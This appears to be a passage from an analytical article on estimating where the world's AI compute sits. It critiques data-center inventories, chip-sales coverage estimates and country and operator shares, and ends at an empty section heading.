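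Xie and colleagues tried to identify AI sites systematically, using a method that Xie and Suh also published in 2026. They started with 14,939 web pages from operators, governments, utilities and other sources, and used commercial directories to find sites and cross-check details. After merging duplicate records and combining buildings on the same campus, they had 9,946 facilities worldwide.

The team then looked for evidence of AI at particular sites. A company's statement that it invests in AI wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show which of its data centers hold the chips. The team screened 2,280 records about 451 candidates and found sufficient evidence for 181, or 1.8% of all the facilities. It labeled the others "unresolved" rather than non-AI.

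That leaves very few known AI sites and no confirmed non-AI sites, which is a problem for an ordinary classifier because it learns by comparing examples of both groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 data centers run AI, but only 20 of them have public evidence of it. An ordinary classifier would treat the other 980 as non-AI, so 80 of its examples would have the wrong label. Training would then penalize it for recognizing those 80 as AI sites, even though they are the ones researchers want to find.

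Positive-unlabeled learning avoids this by treating the 980 as a mixture of AI and other sites in unknown proportions. The program looks for features that are more common among the 20 known sites than in the mixture, and ranks the unlabeled sites by how strongly they show those features.

It is easier to rank facilities by how likely they are to run AI than to estimate the probabilities themselves, which depend on the share of AI sites that have public evidence. Suppose that share is one in five. If 8% of a group of similar facilities have such evidence, about 40% of the group probably run AI. If the share were half, the same 8% would imply only 16%. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably differs greatly between companies and countries.

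### Infrastructure signals and enrichment

Xie and colleagues trained a model on six features of each site: power capacity, power per rack, cooling type, use of liquid cooling, PUE and facility size. Sites built for AI tend to need stronger cooling, and sometimes sturdier floors, because AI racks use so much power. The model was a gradient-boosted decision tree, which combines many short series of yes-or-no questions, each added to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

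The team then reduced the model to simpler rules that combine different kinds of signals. An invented example is "more than 50 MW and liquid cooling". Such rules are easier to inspect than the full model, and a facility doesn't qualify as an AI site just because it is large.

To test a rule, the team held back all the facilities of certain companies during training. Otherwise the model could have learned one company's standard design and appeared accurate simply by recognizing it again. For each rule, the team calculated an enrichment ratio on the companies it had held back:

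Enrichment = share of selected facilities with AI evidence ÷ share of all test facilities with AI evidence

Suppose 10 of 500 test facilities (2%) have public evidence of AI. A rule selects 50 of the facilities, and 5 of those (10%) have such evidence. The enrichment is 5, meaning known AI sites are five times as common among the selected facilities as in the whole test set. An enrichment of 1 would mean the rule was no better than picking at random.

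The ratio doesn't show how many selections are correct. In the example, 45 of the 50 selected facilities have no public evidence of AI use. They could all be undisclosed AI sites or all be ordinary data centers with powerful cooling. The team also ran placebo tests, checked the effect of missing data and reviewed some cases by hand.

The final inventory lists 391 AI-oriented facilities for 2030, including planned ones. Only 181 sites met the standard for direct evidence, so at least 210 must have qualified through their infrastructure.

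### Inclusion weights

Confirmed sites count in full, with a weight of 1. For facilities near the boundary, the team repeatedly added random changes to the evidence and checked whether each facility still ended up in the core group of AI sites. The weight is the share of 5,000 such trials in which it did:

Inclusion weight = trials in which the facility joins the AI core ÷ 5,000

A facility that joins the core in 3,500 trials gets a weight of 0.7, and the inventory counts 70% of its estimated electricity as AI use.

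The weight of 0.7 measures only how stable the site's classification is, not the share of its power that AI uses. A site that runs only AI could have that weight because there is little public evidence about it, and a mixed site with excellent evidence gets a weight of 1 even if most of its servers do other work. If SemiAnalysis is right about Google's Columbus sites, giving them all a weight of 1 would count about twice as much AI capacity as they have.

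The weight isn't a true probability either. If it were, about seven in ten facilities with a weight of 0.7 would turn out to be AI sites. The team has no confirmed non-AI sites to test this with, and it says the weights are not fully calibrated.

These errors may not cancel out. The inventory's total will be too high if it contains many mixed sites with good evidence, and too low if many real AI sites have low weights or are missing. A regional total could look reasonable even if it contains both kinds of error.

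### Estimating each site's power

The inventory also needs a power figure for each site. The team chose among nine kinds of evidence in a fixed order of preference, starting with reported IT power or a validated figure for the whole site. Without either, it could multiply the number of racks by their typical power. For example, 500 racks at 40 kW each would need 20 MW. It could also estimate power from floor area or the number of AI chips. The fixed order avoids the bias that would come from choosing the highest available figure.

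Where information was missing, the team filled it in using similar facilities. This can work for a conventional building but is riskier for an unusual AI campus, because few existing sites resemble it. For example, the inventory's figure of 1.1 GW of AI capacity in Tennessee in 2024 looks high, since Batson found 573 MW of data center capacity of every kind around Memphis a year later. However, Tennessee also has sites outside the Memphis area.

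The whole inventory used an estimated 57.2 TWh of electricity in 2024, with a 90% range of 54.8 to 59.1 TWh, or about 4% either way. This narrow range reflects uncertainty about factors such as opening dates and how heavily sites ran, but it holds reported power figures fixed and leaves out uncertainty about which facilities are AI sites. The uncertainty about which facilities are AI sites could easily be larger than 4%, since more than half of the facilities in the 2030 inventory were counted as AI sites without direct evidence.

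### Where operators publish little

Positive-unlabeled learning keeps the model from treating an operator's silence as proof that a site has no AI, but it can't supply the missing information. A data center without any public record never enters the list of 9,946. If one is listed with only an address and an owner, the rules can't classify it. It stays "unresolved" and adds nothing to the total AI capacity, just as if the team had confirmed that it had no AI.

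The known sites may also be a biased sample, because some companies publish much more than others, as in the dataset of AI supercomputers. If companies that publish little use different buildings, the model will learn from unrepresentative examples. Testing it on companies held back from training only partly helps, because those companies must also have some public evidence of AI. The model can pass that test and still fail on companies that publish almost nothing.

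Differences in disclosure between countries can look like differences in AI capacity. Richardson and colleagues' dataset has gaps caused by underreporting, especially for China. Xie and colleagues estimated that the United States had 67% of the world's AI capacity in 2024, but some of that lead could reflect better records. A useful check would be to hide public evidence for some known AI sites until their records were as sparse as those in a secretive country, then see how many the rules for identifying AI sites still found.

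Outside researchers should be able to try this. Xie and colleagues have given reviewers the full list of facilities and the code, and they plan a public archive when the paper is published. The archive would make their inventory far easier to check than any broker's.

### Classification by language model

Danbo Chen and five coauthors took a very different approach in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, forecasting where Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple would build AI data centers by 2030. They collected company filings, policy documents and news from 2015 to 2025, and used software to retrieve the passages most relevant to each company's plans. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to predict from those passages where each company would expand.

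The tone of the passages affected the result. Each region received a sentiment score S, from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive, and a relevance score R. The team calculated the likelihood of expansion in region i as:

P(i) = S(i) × R(i) ÷ the sum of S × R over all regions

This formula can give impossible probabilities. If three regions all have a relevance of 0.5 and have sentiment scores of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, their probabilities come out at 80%, 40% and −20%. The scores would need to be adjusted first, and the paper doesn't describe how. Even when the scores are positive, a company that writes cheerfully about a region may just be trying to please local officials.

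The model's other inputs are also weakly tied to individual sites. GPT-4o-mini supplied the number of AI chips at each location, their average power and how heavily they ran, with short notes on its assumptions. The researchers set the share of each company's computing that goes to AI. For Oracle, it is 25% in 2025 and rises to 50% from 2028. A single company-wide share can't distinguish Stargate Abilene from an Oracle site that runs ordinary business databases. For older data centers, the researchers divided each company's electricity among regions by the number of campuses in each, which has the same weakness as counting buildings.

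Limiting the study to six companies leaves out SpaceXAI, the company behind Colossus 2, and every Chinese company.

Language models can be useful in this work when people check the output, as Pilz and colleagues did for their dataset of AI supercomputers. A reader can compare a chip count that GPT-4o extracted with the original web page, but a prediction that combines tone, relevance and the model's own judgment is much harder to trace. Xie and colleagues can also leave a facility unresolved, while the forecasting system has to produce a number for every site it includes.

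The forecast has one outside check. The six companies' data centers would use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030, and the paper compares this with a forecast by the International Energy Agency of 945 TWh for all data centers. It assumes that hyperscalers use 70% of the total and that the six companies account for 40% of hyperscale use:

945 TWh × 0.70 × 0.40 = 265 TWh

The result is within the predicted range, although the two percentages seem to have been swapped. A note elsewhere in the paper gives hyperscalers 41% of world capacity and the six companies 70 to 75% of hyperscale capacity, but the product is almost the same either way. The check covers only a worldwide total for all kinds of computing, so it would give the same result even if the model had put every AI site in the wrong region.

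## How much of the world's AI compute do the maps miss?

Chip sales give an idea of how much compute is in data centers that nobody has found. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of AI data centers covers 46% of the world's operating AI compute. The 90% confidence interval is 30% to 79%, so the database could be missing between 21% and 70% of the total.

The estimate is a ratio:

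Coverage = compute at known sites ÷ compute of all AI chips in operation

The numerator comes from the site-by-site estimates. For the denominator, Epoch AI estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold, excluding the latest quarter's sales because it assumes those chips are not yet installed.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute. It reports revenue from computing hardware every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, mostly using comments from earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price:

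Chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price per chip

For example, Nvidia earned $11 billion in revenue from its Blackwell generation in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $37,000 per GPU, that would be about 300,000 GPUs, or 750,000 H100e. Epoch AI considers prices from $33,000 to $42,000 plausible for GB200 hardware. That price range alone would put the count anywhere from 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs.

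Nvidia reported shipping 4 million GPUs of the older Hopper generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, compared with 4.3 million and 2.54 million in Epoch AI's model. Because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, using Nvidia's figures instead would raise the estimated world total at that time by about 5%.

Chip counts are harder to estimate for the other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue and divides it by a price per chip calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. AMD reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, and the estimate for 2024 relies heavily on its statement that AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion.

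Amazon mostly uses its own chips or rents them out, so the number of chips can't be estimated by dividing sales revenue by price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) started from the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI had estimated at New Carlisle and a second campus in Mississippi, judged that these were about half of the total, and settled on 2.5 million. Using that total to measure coverage of Trainium2 would be circular, because it already assumes coverage of about 50%. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed. The circularity had a limited effect on the overall estimate, since Trainium2 made up only about 10% of the compute sold by September 2025.

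For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and Bloomberg reported about 300,000, while the US Commerce Department put all of Huawei's AI chips at 200,000. Epoch AI chose about 600,000 of the 910C and 200,000 of an older model, together equal to 530,000 H100e. That is about 4% of the compute sold worldwide that year, so the disagreement matters far more for China's share than for the world total.

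Epoch AI doesn't track every chipmaker, which makes coverage look too high, and it doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes coverage look too low. Both effects are probably small, because the companies it tracks make most of the world's AI compute and old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock.

### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100e. In May 2026, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million H100e were operating at that point if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

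There is little evidence on the delay between a chip's sale and its installation. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before any data center has them, so the full delay can be longer than the installation time.

If recent growth continues, the total AI compute sold would reach roughly 39 to 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026, up from 16 million a year earlier. The lower figure is based on quarterly sales, which have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 4 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025 would be followed by about 5, 6.3 and 8 million in the next three quarters. The higher figure applies the 2.6-fold annual growth in compute capacity given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*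 to the 16 million sold by September 2025.

If the world has 39 million H100e and 46% of it is at known sites, those sites hold about 18 million. The database's power figures give a similar number. Its five largest sites average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and at that density the database's full 15.7 GW would hold 17 million.

### Coverage since 2025

Pilz and colleagues estimated that the older dataset of GPU clusters had 10 to 20% coverage. They based this on its share of the total performance of all AI chips ever produced, which was about 10%, and its share of the chips held by the largest companies, which was about 15%.

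Epoch AI's later sales data supports that range. The American, Chinese and EU systems in the dataset totaled 1.01 million H100e. Epoch AI's quarterly medians add up to 6.9 million H100e sold by the end of 2024 and 9.6 million by the end of March 2025. Those systems therefore made up 15% of world compute allowing a one-quarter delay after sale, or 11% with no delay.

The newer database started at a similar level, with about a sixth of the compute delivered by its launch.

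| Date | Dataset | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPU clusters | 470 | 10–20% |
| November 2025 | AI data centers | 13 | about 17% |
| July 2026 | AI data centers | more than 60 | about 27% |
| September 16, 2026 | AI data centers | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | AI data centers | 99 (late November) | 46% |

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives the 27% figure for July and puts the sites' combined capacity at about 12 million H100e. The two numbers are inconsistent if both refer to operating chips. If 12 million were 27% of the total, the world would have had 44 million H100e running in July, well above the roughly 31 million sold by the end of June. The 12 million probably includes sites under construction.

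The jump to 44% by September also seems too large to come only from new construction. Epoch AI had mapped 75 sites in early August and 86 six weeks later, and some of the added sites had presumably been running for months.

Coverage then rose by only two percentage points while the database gained 13 sites. The world's stock of chips grows by about a quarter every three months, so Epoch AI has to find compute at the same pace to keep coverage level. Much of the database's recent growth has come from sites Epoch AI already knew about. Between two versions of the database in November 2026, total IT power rose from 15.1 GW to 15.7 GW, and half of the increase was at Colossus 2.

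### Why the interval is so wide

The interval for the true coverage runs from 30% to 79%, or from about 1.5 times lower to 1.7 times higher than the central estimate. If the known sites hold exactly 18 million H100e, this interval puts the world total between 23 million and 60 million.

Both halves of the ratio are uncertain. Most of the intervals in the sales data span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI. These intervals are for individual chips and quarters, and some of the errors cancel in the total. For a mapped site, power is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4, and compute is more uncertain because the chip type is often a guess.

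Moderate errors in the two totals can produce a wide interval. If the compute at known sites and the world total are each uncertain by a factor of 1.35, and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, which is close to the lower side of Epoch AI's interval.

Coverage also depends on how long chips take to install. With 18 million H100e at known sites, a two-quarter delay would raise coverage from 46% to about 57%, because fewer chips would count as operating.

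Some errors partly cancel when estimating the share of the world's AI compute that the maps cover. Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from what its owner was buying, so overestimating how many fast chips the owner bought can raise both the mapped compute and the estimated world total.

Errors that hardly affect global coverage can still matter for one country. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimates for two Huawei sites, at Horinger and Wuhu, from a combined 186,000 to 134,000 H100e. This reduced the two sites' combined compute by 28% but the database's total by only about 0.3%.

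### What missing sites do to a country's share

Suppose a dataset covers a fraction c of the world's compute, and a country has a share s of the compute in the dataset. The country also has some unknown share m of the missing compute. Its true share is then:

True share = c × s + (1 − c) × m

The true share must lie between cs, if none of the missing compute is in the country (m = 0), and cs + (1 − c), if all of it is (m = 1).

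For the dataset of GPU clusters, c was about 0.15 and the recorded US share was 0.75. The lower limit is 0.15 × 0.75, or 11%, and the upper limit is 85 percentage points higher, at 96%. The same calculation for China, with a recorded share of 15%, gives 2% to 87%. Without further assumptions, the dataset couldn't show that the United States had more compute than China.

Higher coverage narrows the range. The table keeps the recorded share at 75% so that only coverage changes.

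| Coverage | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11% | 96% |
| 30% | 23% | 93% |
| 46% | 35% | 89% |
| 79% | 59% | 80% |

Individual sites in the current database set limits on the US share without the 75% assumption. The five largest sites are all in the United States and have 28% of the database's IT power. One site in Malaysia and three in China, at Horinger, Wuhu and Ulanqab, have about 6%, so the US share of the database is between 28% and 94%. If shares of power are treated as rough shares of compute, the United States has at least 0.46 × 0.28, or 13%, of the world's AI compute, and at most about 97%. A full count by country would narrow this range only to 54 points, because the database misses 54% of the world's AI compute.

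The database locates only 46% of the world's AI compute. Even if all of that 46% were in the United States, it wouldn't be enough to show that most of the world's AI compute is there.

### Narrowing the range

The usual assumption is that the missing compute has the same distribution as the known compute. In that case m equals s, and the recorded share is correct at any level of coverage. Otherwise the error is:

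True share − recorded share = (1 − c) × (m − s)

A dataset with high coverage can therefore be less accurate than a small but representative one. If a dataset covers 46% of compute, and a country's share of the missing compute is 30 percentage points below its recorded share, the recorded share is about 16 points too high. At 15% coverage, a difference of 5 points would give an error of about 4 points.

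Suppose a map places 75% of the AI compute it records in the United States, which is odds of 3 to 1. If researchers are twice as likely to find a given amount of compute in the United States as elsewhere, the true odds are 1.5 to 1, or a share of 60%. If they are half as likely to find it there, the true odds are 6 to 1, or a share of 86%. The United States has a majority unless its compute is at least three times as easy to find.

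Sales and ownership data can also set limits on the unlocated compute. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The chips sold in 2024 and 2025 come to about 710,000 H100e, or 3.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. If they are all in China, the country has at least that much AI compute, whether or not anyone has found the buildings that house it.

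The best clue to the US share is that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If two-thirds of that were in the United States, that compute alone would be 47% of the world total. The two-thirds is only an assumption, since these companies also have many data centers abroad.

### Was the older sample representative?

The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues included a much larger share of Meta's chips than of Google's, so it clearly wasn't representative by company, although they believed its overall distribution was "broadly representative". It also favored well-known machines, and included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's records.

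A dataset can miss most of a company's compute and still get each country's share about right. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose a dataset missed all of it but correctly put 75% of the rest in the United States. The true US share would be 71% if 60% of Google's compute were in the United States, and 79% if 90% were.

China provides a more direct test, because IDC's national totals put the dataset's coverage there at 12 to 14% from 2020 to 2022, about the same as its coverage of the world. A country's true share can be calculated from the two coverage rates:

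True share = recorded share × world coverage ÷ coverage of that country

If China has 15% of the recorded compute, and the records cover 13% of China's compute and 10 to 20% of the world's, China's true share would be between 12 and 23%. This range is much narrower than 2 to 87%, and it supports the claim that the United States was well ahead.

The weakness is that the coverage figures for China are more than two years older than the country shares. If coverage of China had fallen to 8% by March 2025, while world coverage was 15%, China's true share would have been 28%. So "broadly representative" reasonably describes the two countries' ranking, but the evidence isn't good enough to treat 75% and 15% as precise shares.

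### Who is missing, and which way it pushes the result

The newer database is a different sample, with its own gaps. Some probably make the US share look too high and others too low.

| Gap in the database | Likely effect on the recorded US share |
|---|---|
| Sites under 100 MW | Unclear, since both the United States and other countries have many |
| Older cloud buildings | Too low, if most are in the United States |
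| Sites opened before 2024 | Small, unless owners have installed newer chips |
| Secretive operators | Too high if they are mainly Chinese, too low if mainly American |
| Places without online permits | Too high, because many US authorities publish them |
| Lower size threshold outside the United States | Too low |

Small sites could account for much of the missing compute. If the missing chips use power as efficiently as the known ones, they need about 18 GW of IT power, or about 370 sites of 50 MW each.

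Because of the 2024 cutoff, the maps may miss some old chips, but they could miss much more compute in new chips installed in older buildings. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total only about 1.6 million H100e in Epoch AI's sales data, or roughly 4% of the estimated stock in September 2026. A hyperscaler that replaces ordinary servers with AI servers may leave few signs outside, especially in Amazon's standard buildings.

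When permits are missing, planned sites are harder to map than operating ones, because satellite images can still show the cooling equipment once a building is up.

Epoch AI's lower size threshold outside the United States gives better coverage of smaller countries, but it can understate the US share. Suppose the United States has ten sites of 150 MW and twenty of 60 MW, and the rest of the world has half as many of each. The true US share is 67%. If the database includes every foreign site but only the American ones above 100 MW, the recorded US share is 53%.

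## How is AI compute divided among countries, and who controls it?

Despite these gaps, the main estimates all put the United States far ahead of every other country. Its share ranges from 54% to about 81%, depending mostly on what the researchers count. The lowest figure comes from Synergy Research Group, which also counts ordinary cloud computing, and the highest from a sample of sites in Epoch AI's database. Xie and colleagues put the US share at 67% in 2024. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a think-tank paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts it at almost three-quarters.

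| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Coverage | Method | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | September to November 2026 | IT power | Sample of 31 of 99 sites, with about half of the database's power | Satellite images, permits and company disclosures | about 81% |
| Xie and colleagues | 2024 | Power of AI-oriented sites | 13.8 GW worldwide | Public records and rules for recognizing AI sites | 67% |
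| Xie and colleagues | 2030, if companies build what they have disclosed | Power of AI-oriented sites | 48.5 GW worldwide | The same, plus expansion plans | 73% |
| Synergy | 2025 | Data center capacity for all computing | Large cloud and internet companies | Company-by-company tracking | 54% |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | May 2025 | Performance of GPU clusters | 10–20% of world AI compute | Epoch AI's older dataset | almost 75% |

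The first row adds up individual sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, on a news site that republishes Epoch AI's figures, shows the nine sites with the most IT power. Globaia (2026), an interactive chart of a September version of the data, shows the 22 sites with the least projected compute. These 31 sites have about 8.1 GW, using Epoch AI's late November figures for the five largest. The United States has 81% of that, Malaysia 11% and China 5%. Britain, Indonesia, Norway and Australia share the other 3%.

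The mid-sized sites could be distributed differently among countries. The foreign sites in the sample and Huawei's site at Wuhu have a combined 1.7 GW, so the US share of the whole database is at most 89%. If all 68 other sites were abroad, the US share would be 42%, but at least 27 of them are in just five US states.

### Which differences are real

Synergy's figure is lower mainly because it counts large companies' data centers, whatever they run, but Richardson and colleagues cite the 54% as a share of the world's compute capacity instead. Press coverage often blurs the same distinction. TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers* says the United States has 15 of the 20 biggest AI data centers, but its summary describes hyperscale markets, each of which contains many data centers.

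Phillips-Robins and colleagues link to Epoch AI's older dataset of GPU clusters for their figure, so it isn't an independent estimate. The table draws on three separate research efforts, not four, and the agreement between its first and last rows is weaker evidence than it looks.

Xie and colleagues' 67% and the 81% from Epoch AI's sites could both be roughly right. The 67% is for 2024 and includes mixed-use buildings, while the 81% is for late 2026 and is weighted toward very large campuses, most of which are American.

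Measuring compute in megawatts also makes China's share look larger, and the US share smaller, than measuring it in operations per second. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026), Huawei's Horinger site has 242 MW of IT power, which is 19% as much as Colossus 2, but only about 7% as much computing capacity.

Two sources disagree about whether South Korea has a lot of AI compute or almost none. Xie and colleagues group it with the United States and China as the core of AI electricity use in 2024. The three countries used 45.5 of the world's 57.2 TWh, with 38.0 TWh of that in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing in June 2026, found no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips in South Korea. Part of the gap may come from Xie and colleagues' broader definition of an AI site, but only better evidence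 about individual Korean buildings would settle the disagreement.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also described Australia as having no major site. Epoch AI estimates that the company Firmus later started operating 18,400 Nvidia GPUs in Melbourne, in August 2026. At 41 MW, the site is small by American standards.

Estimates for China also differ. Xie and colleagues expect it to have 2.5 GW in 2030, or 5% of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to estimate that China's share, measured in gigawatts, is already around 11%. The figure from Xie and colleagues' inventory may be lower partly because Chinese companies disclose so little.

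### Johor

The two largest foreign sites in Epoch AI's database are both in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In the November 18, 2026 version, the DayOne Nusajaya campus had 473 MW of IT power and DayOne Kempas had 422 MW. Together they had almost 6% of the power in the database, and each was larger than Microsoft's first building at Fairwater Wisconsin.

AIAIAI.FYI also lists "planned" capacities of 662 MW and 590 MW for the two campuses. These are almost certainly the same capacity measured as facility power instead of IT power, not expansions of 40%. Both figures are 1.4 times the IT power, which is Epoch AI's usual ratio for facility power, and both have completion dates in early October. Stargate Abilene's two figures on the same list, 824 MW and 1,154 MW, differ by the same ratio.

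Johor, Malaysia, has more power than the Horinger, Wuhu and Zhangbei sites in China, which have about 608 MW combined. That doesn't mean Malaysia has more AI compute than China. Globaia's *The Build-out* warns that only three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese, because so little about Chinese sites can be verified from open sources.

Chip shipments to Malaysia are a poor substitute for evidence about sites there, because some of the chips have probably since left the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips.

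### The Gulf

Most of the Gulf's AI compute in public lists is still only planned. Developers have announced 5 GW for the Abu Dhabi campus that includes Stargate UAE, and about 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi total includes a 1.5 GW data center at NEOM, a development on the Red Sea. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, describes the data center as designed for net-zero operation.

Stargate UAE had no operating capacity on November 18, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW on December 1, but its latest high-resolution image was a year old. That image showed two partly finished buildings that looked three to six months behind Khazna's delayed building in Ajman. Epoch AI still put them on the same December schedule because construction had been moving faster than at Ajman.

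Export limits may constrain the campus more than construction does. According to Epoch AI, reported agreements suggest that G42, an Emirati technology company, or Oracle, or each of them, can buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch AI expects 253,000 H100e in the first 200 MW, which is about one year's allowance at 2.5 H100e per chip, and projects 2,021,000 H100e by January 2028. To supply the additional 1.77 million with another 100,000 chips, each chip would have to match about 18 H100s, or about nine if both companies have an allowance. Nvidia's current chips match about 2.5, so the projection depends on much faster chips, a larger allowance, or both.

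Public information about the region has also become scarcer. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives only the city. Citing the geopolitical situation, the directory now restricts addresses and coordinates in parts of the Middle East to paying clients.

### Europe, India and Japan

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less compute than New Carlisle. Epoch AI's data on two European sites is consistent with that estimate. Google's Waltham Cross site, north of London, has about 124,000 H100e, and the American cloud company CoreWeave has about 51,000 in southern Norway. Together they have 21% of the 818,000 H100e that New Carlisle had in late November. The comparison leaves out smaller sites and AI servers in ordinary cloud buildings, where Europe may have much of its compute.

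For some countries, nearly all the capacity in forecasts for 2030 would be added after 2024. Xie and colleagues expect Britain's AI electricity use to grow 28-fold between 2024 and 2030, so growth since 2024 would make up 96% of the 2030 total. That share would be 90% in India, where use would grow 9.7-fold, and 88% in Malaysia, where it would grow 8.1-fold. Singapore's use would rise by only 58% and the Netherlands' by 67%, so their forecasts depend much less on future construction.

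Britain's projected 28-fold growth in AI electricity use, to 8.1 TWh in 2030, starts from only about 0.3 TWh in 2024. The Waltham Cross data centre, which opened in September 2025, would use about 0.5 to 0.6 TWh a year for its computing equipment alone if it ran at 60 to 80% of capacity. That one building may therefore have more than doubled Britain's AI electricity use.

Xie and colleagues project that emissions from Japan's AI data centers will rise 3.8-fold by 2030, which suggests that electricity use will grow at least as much unless the grid becomes dirtier. India has announced three projects, of 3, 1 and 1 GW, according to Europe 2031.

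### How much of this will be built

Announced capacity outside the United States far exceeds what appears in Xie and colleagues' inventory of disclosed plans. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale announcements in six countries: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Xie and colleagues' 2030 total leaves only 9.3 GW for all countries other than the United States, China and Britain combined. Some of the 24 GW may be due after 2030, and Xie and colleagues discount early-stage projects. Even so, both figures can hold only if at least 60% of the announced capacity is late, canceled or missing from the inventory.

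The two sources differ even more on Europe. Europe 2031 projects 21 GW there by 2031, while Xie and colleagues count 13.2 GW in 2030 for the whole world outside the United States. Europe 2031 projects a share of future growth, including projects nobody has announced, whereas Xie and colleagues count only projects with a public record. The extra year alone can't explain the gap.

The rise in the US share to 73% also depends on four campuses that account for 10.1 GW of the expected 2030 capacity: Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania (which has no disclosed operator), and Stargate Abilene. Without them, the US share in 2030 would be 66%, about the same as in 2024. Abilene is largely running already, but the other three were still mostly plans.

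Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to estimate where companies will want to build, and found that speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the data center less than that delay. The United States and the UAE rank highest because major projects there move fastest, and Germany ranks last because projects there take longest.

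These rankings depend on how quickly each country builds. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. The UAE would fall to fourth if war in the Middle East slowed its projects by a year and a half. The model estimates returns for investors, so a high rank doesn't mean a country will get the chips, especially if it needs another government's permission to buy them.

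### Who runs data centers outside the United States

A country doesn't necessarily control the AI compute located within its borders. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson and colleagues looked at who operates 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, representing $360 billion of investment.

The team searched for projects in 193 countries with Perplexity, an AI search tool, then checked the underlying web pages by hand. It counted a company as an operator if the company ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because chip numbers were rarely public, the team used investment as a stand-in for compute.

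| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value. They were worth about $1.2 billion on average, roughly four times as much as projects without an identified operator.

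American companies' share of investment is between 48%, if they run none of the projects whose operator is unknown, and 84%, if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share is 75%. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%, and the share among those with a known operator is also 75%.

The 75% figure is probably too high. The team started with a list of well-known cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so it was more likely to identify them than a small local operator. However, hyperscalers also rent space under confidential terms, so some of the unidentified projects could be theirs. The Chinese figures are probably too low because of underreporting.

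The dataset's collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before work started on Stargate UAE and many of the other largest foreign AI projects. Investment is an imperfect measure of compute because construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts.

American and Chinese operators mostly worked in different countries. In 26 countries, all the investment with an identified American or Chinese operator was American-run, and in eight it was all Chinese-run. The Chinese-run projects were concentrated in Africa, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in South Asia. Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

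The US government could claim authority over roughly 85 to 94% of the world's AI compute, if 67% of it is in the United States and American companies operate 56 to 81% of the rest. This estimate assumes that investment tracks compute and that the older projects resemble current ones. Ownership data also shows a large American share. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Those figures exclude other American owners such as SpaceXAI.

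### Territory or ownership

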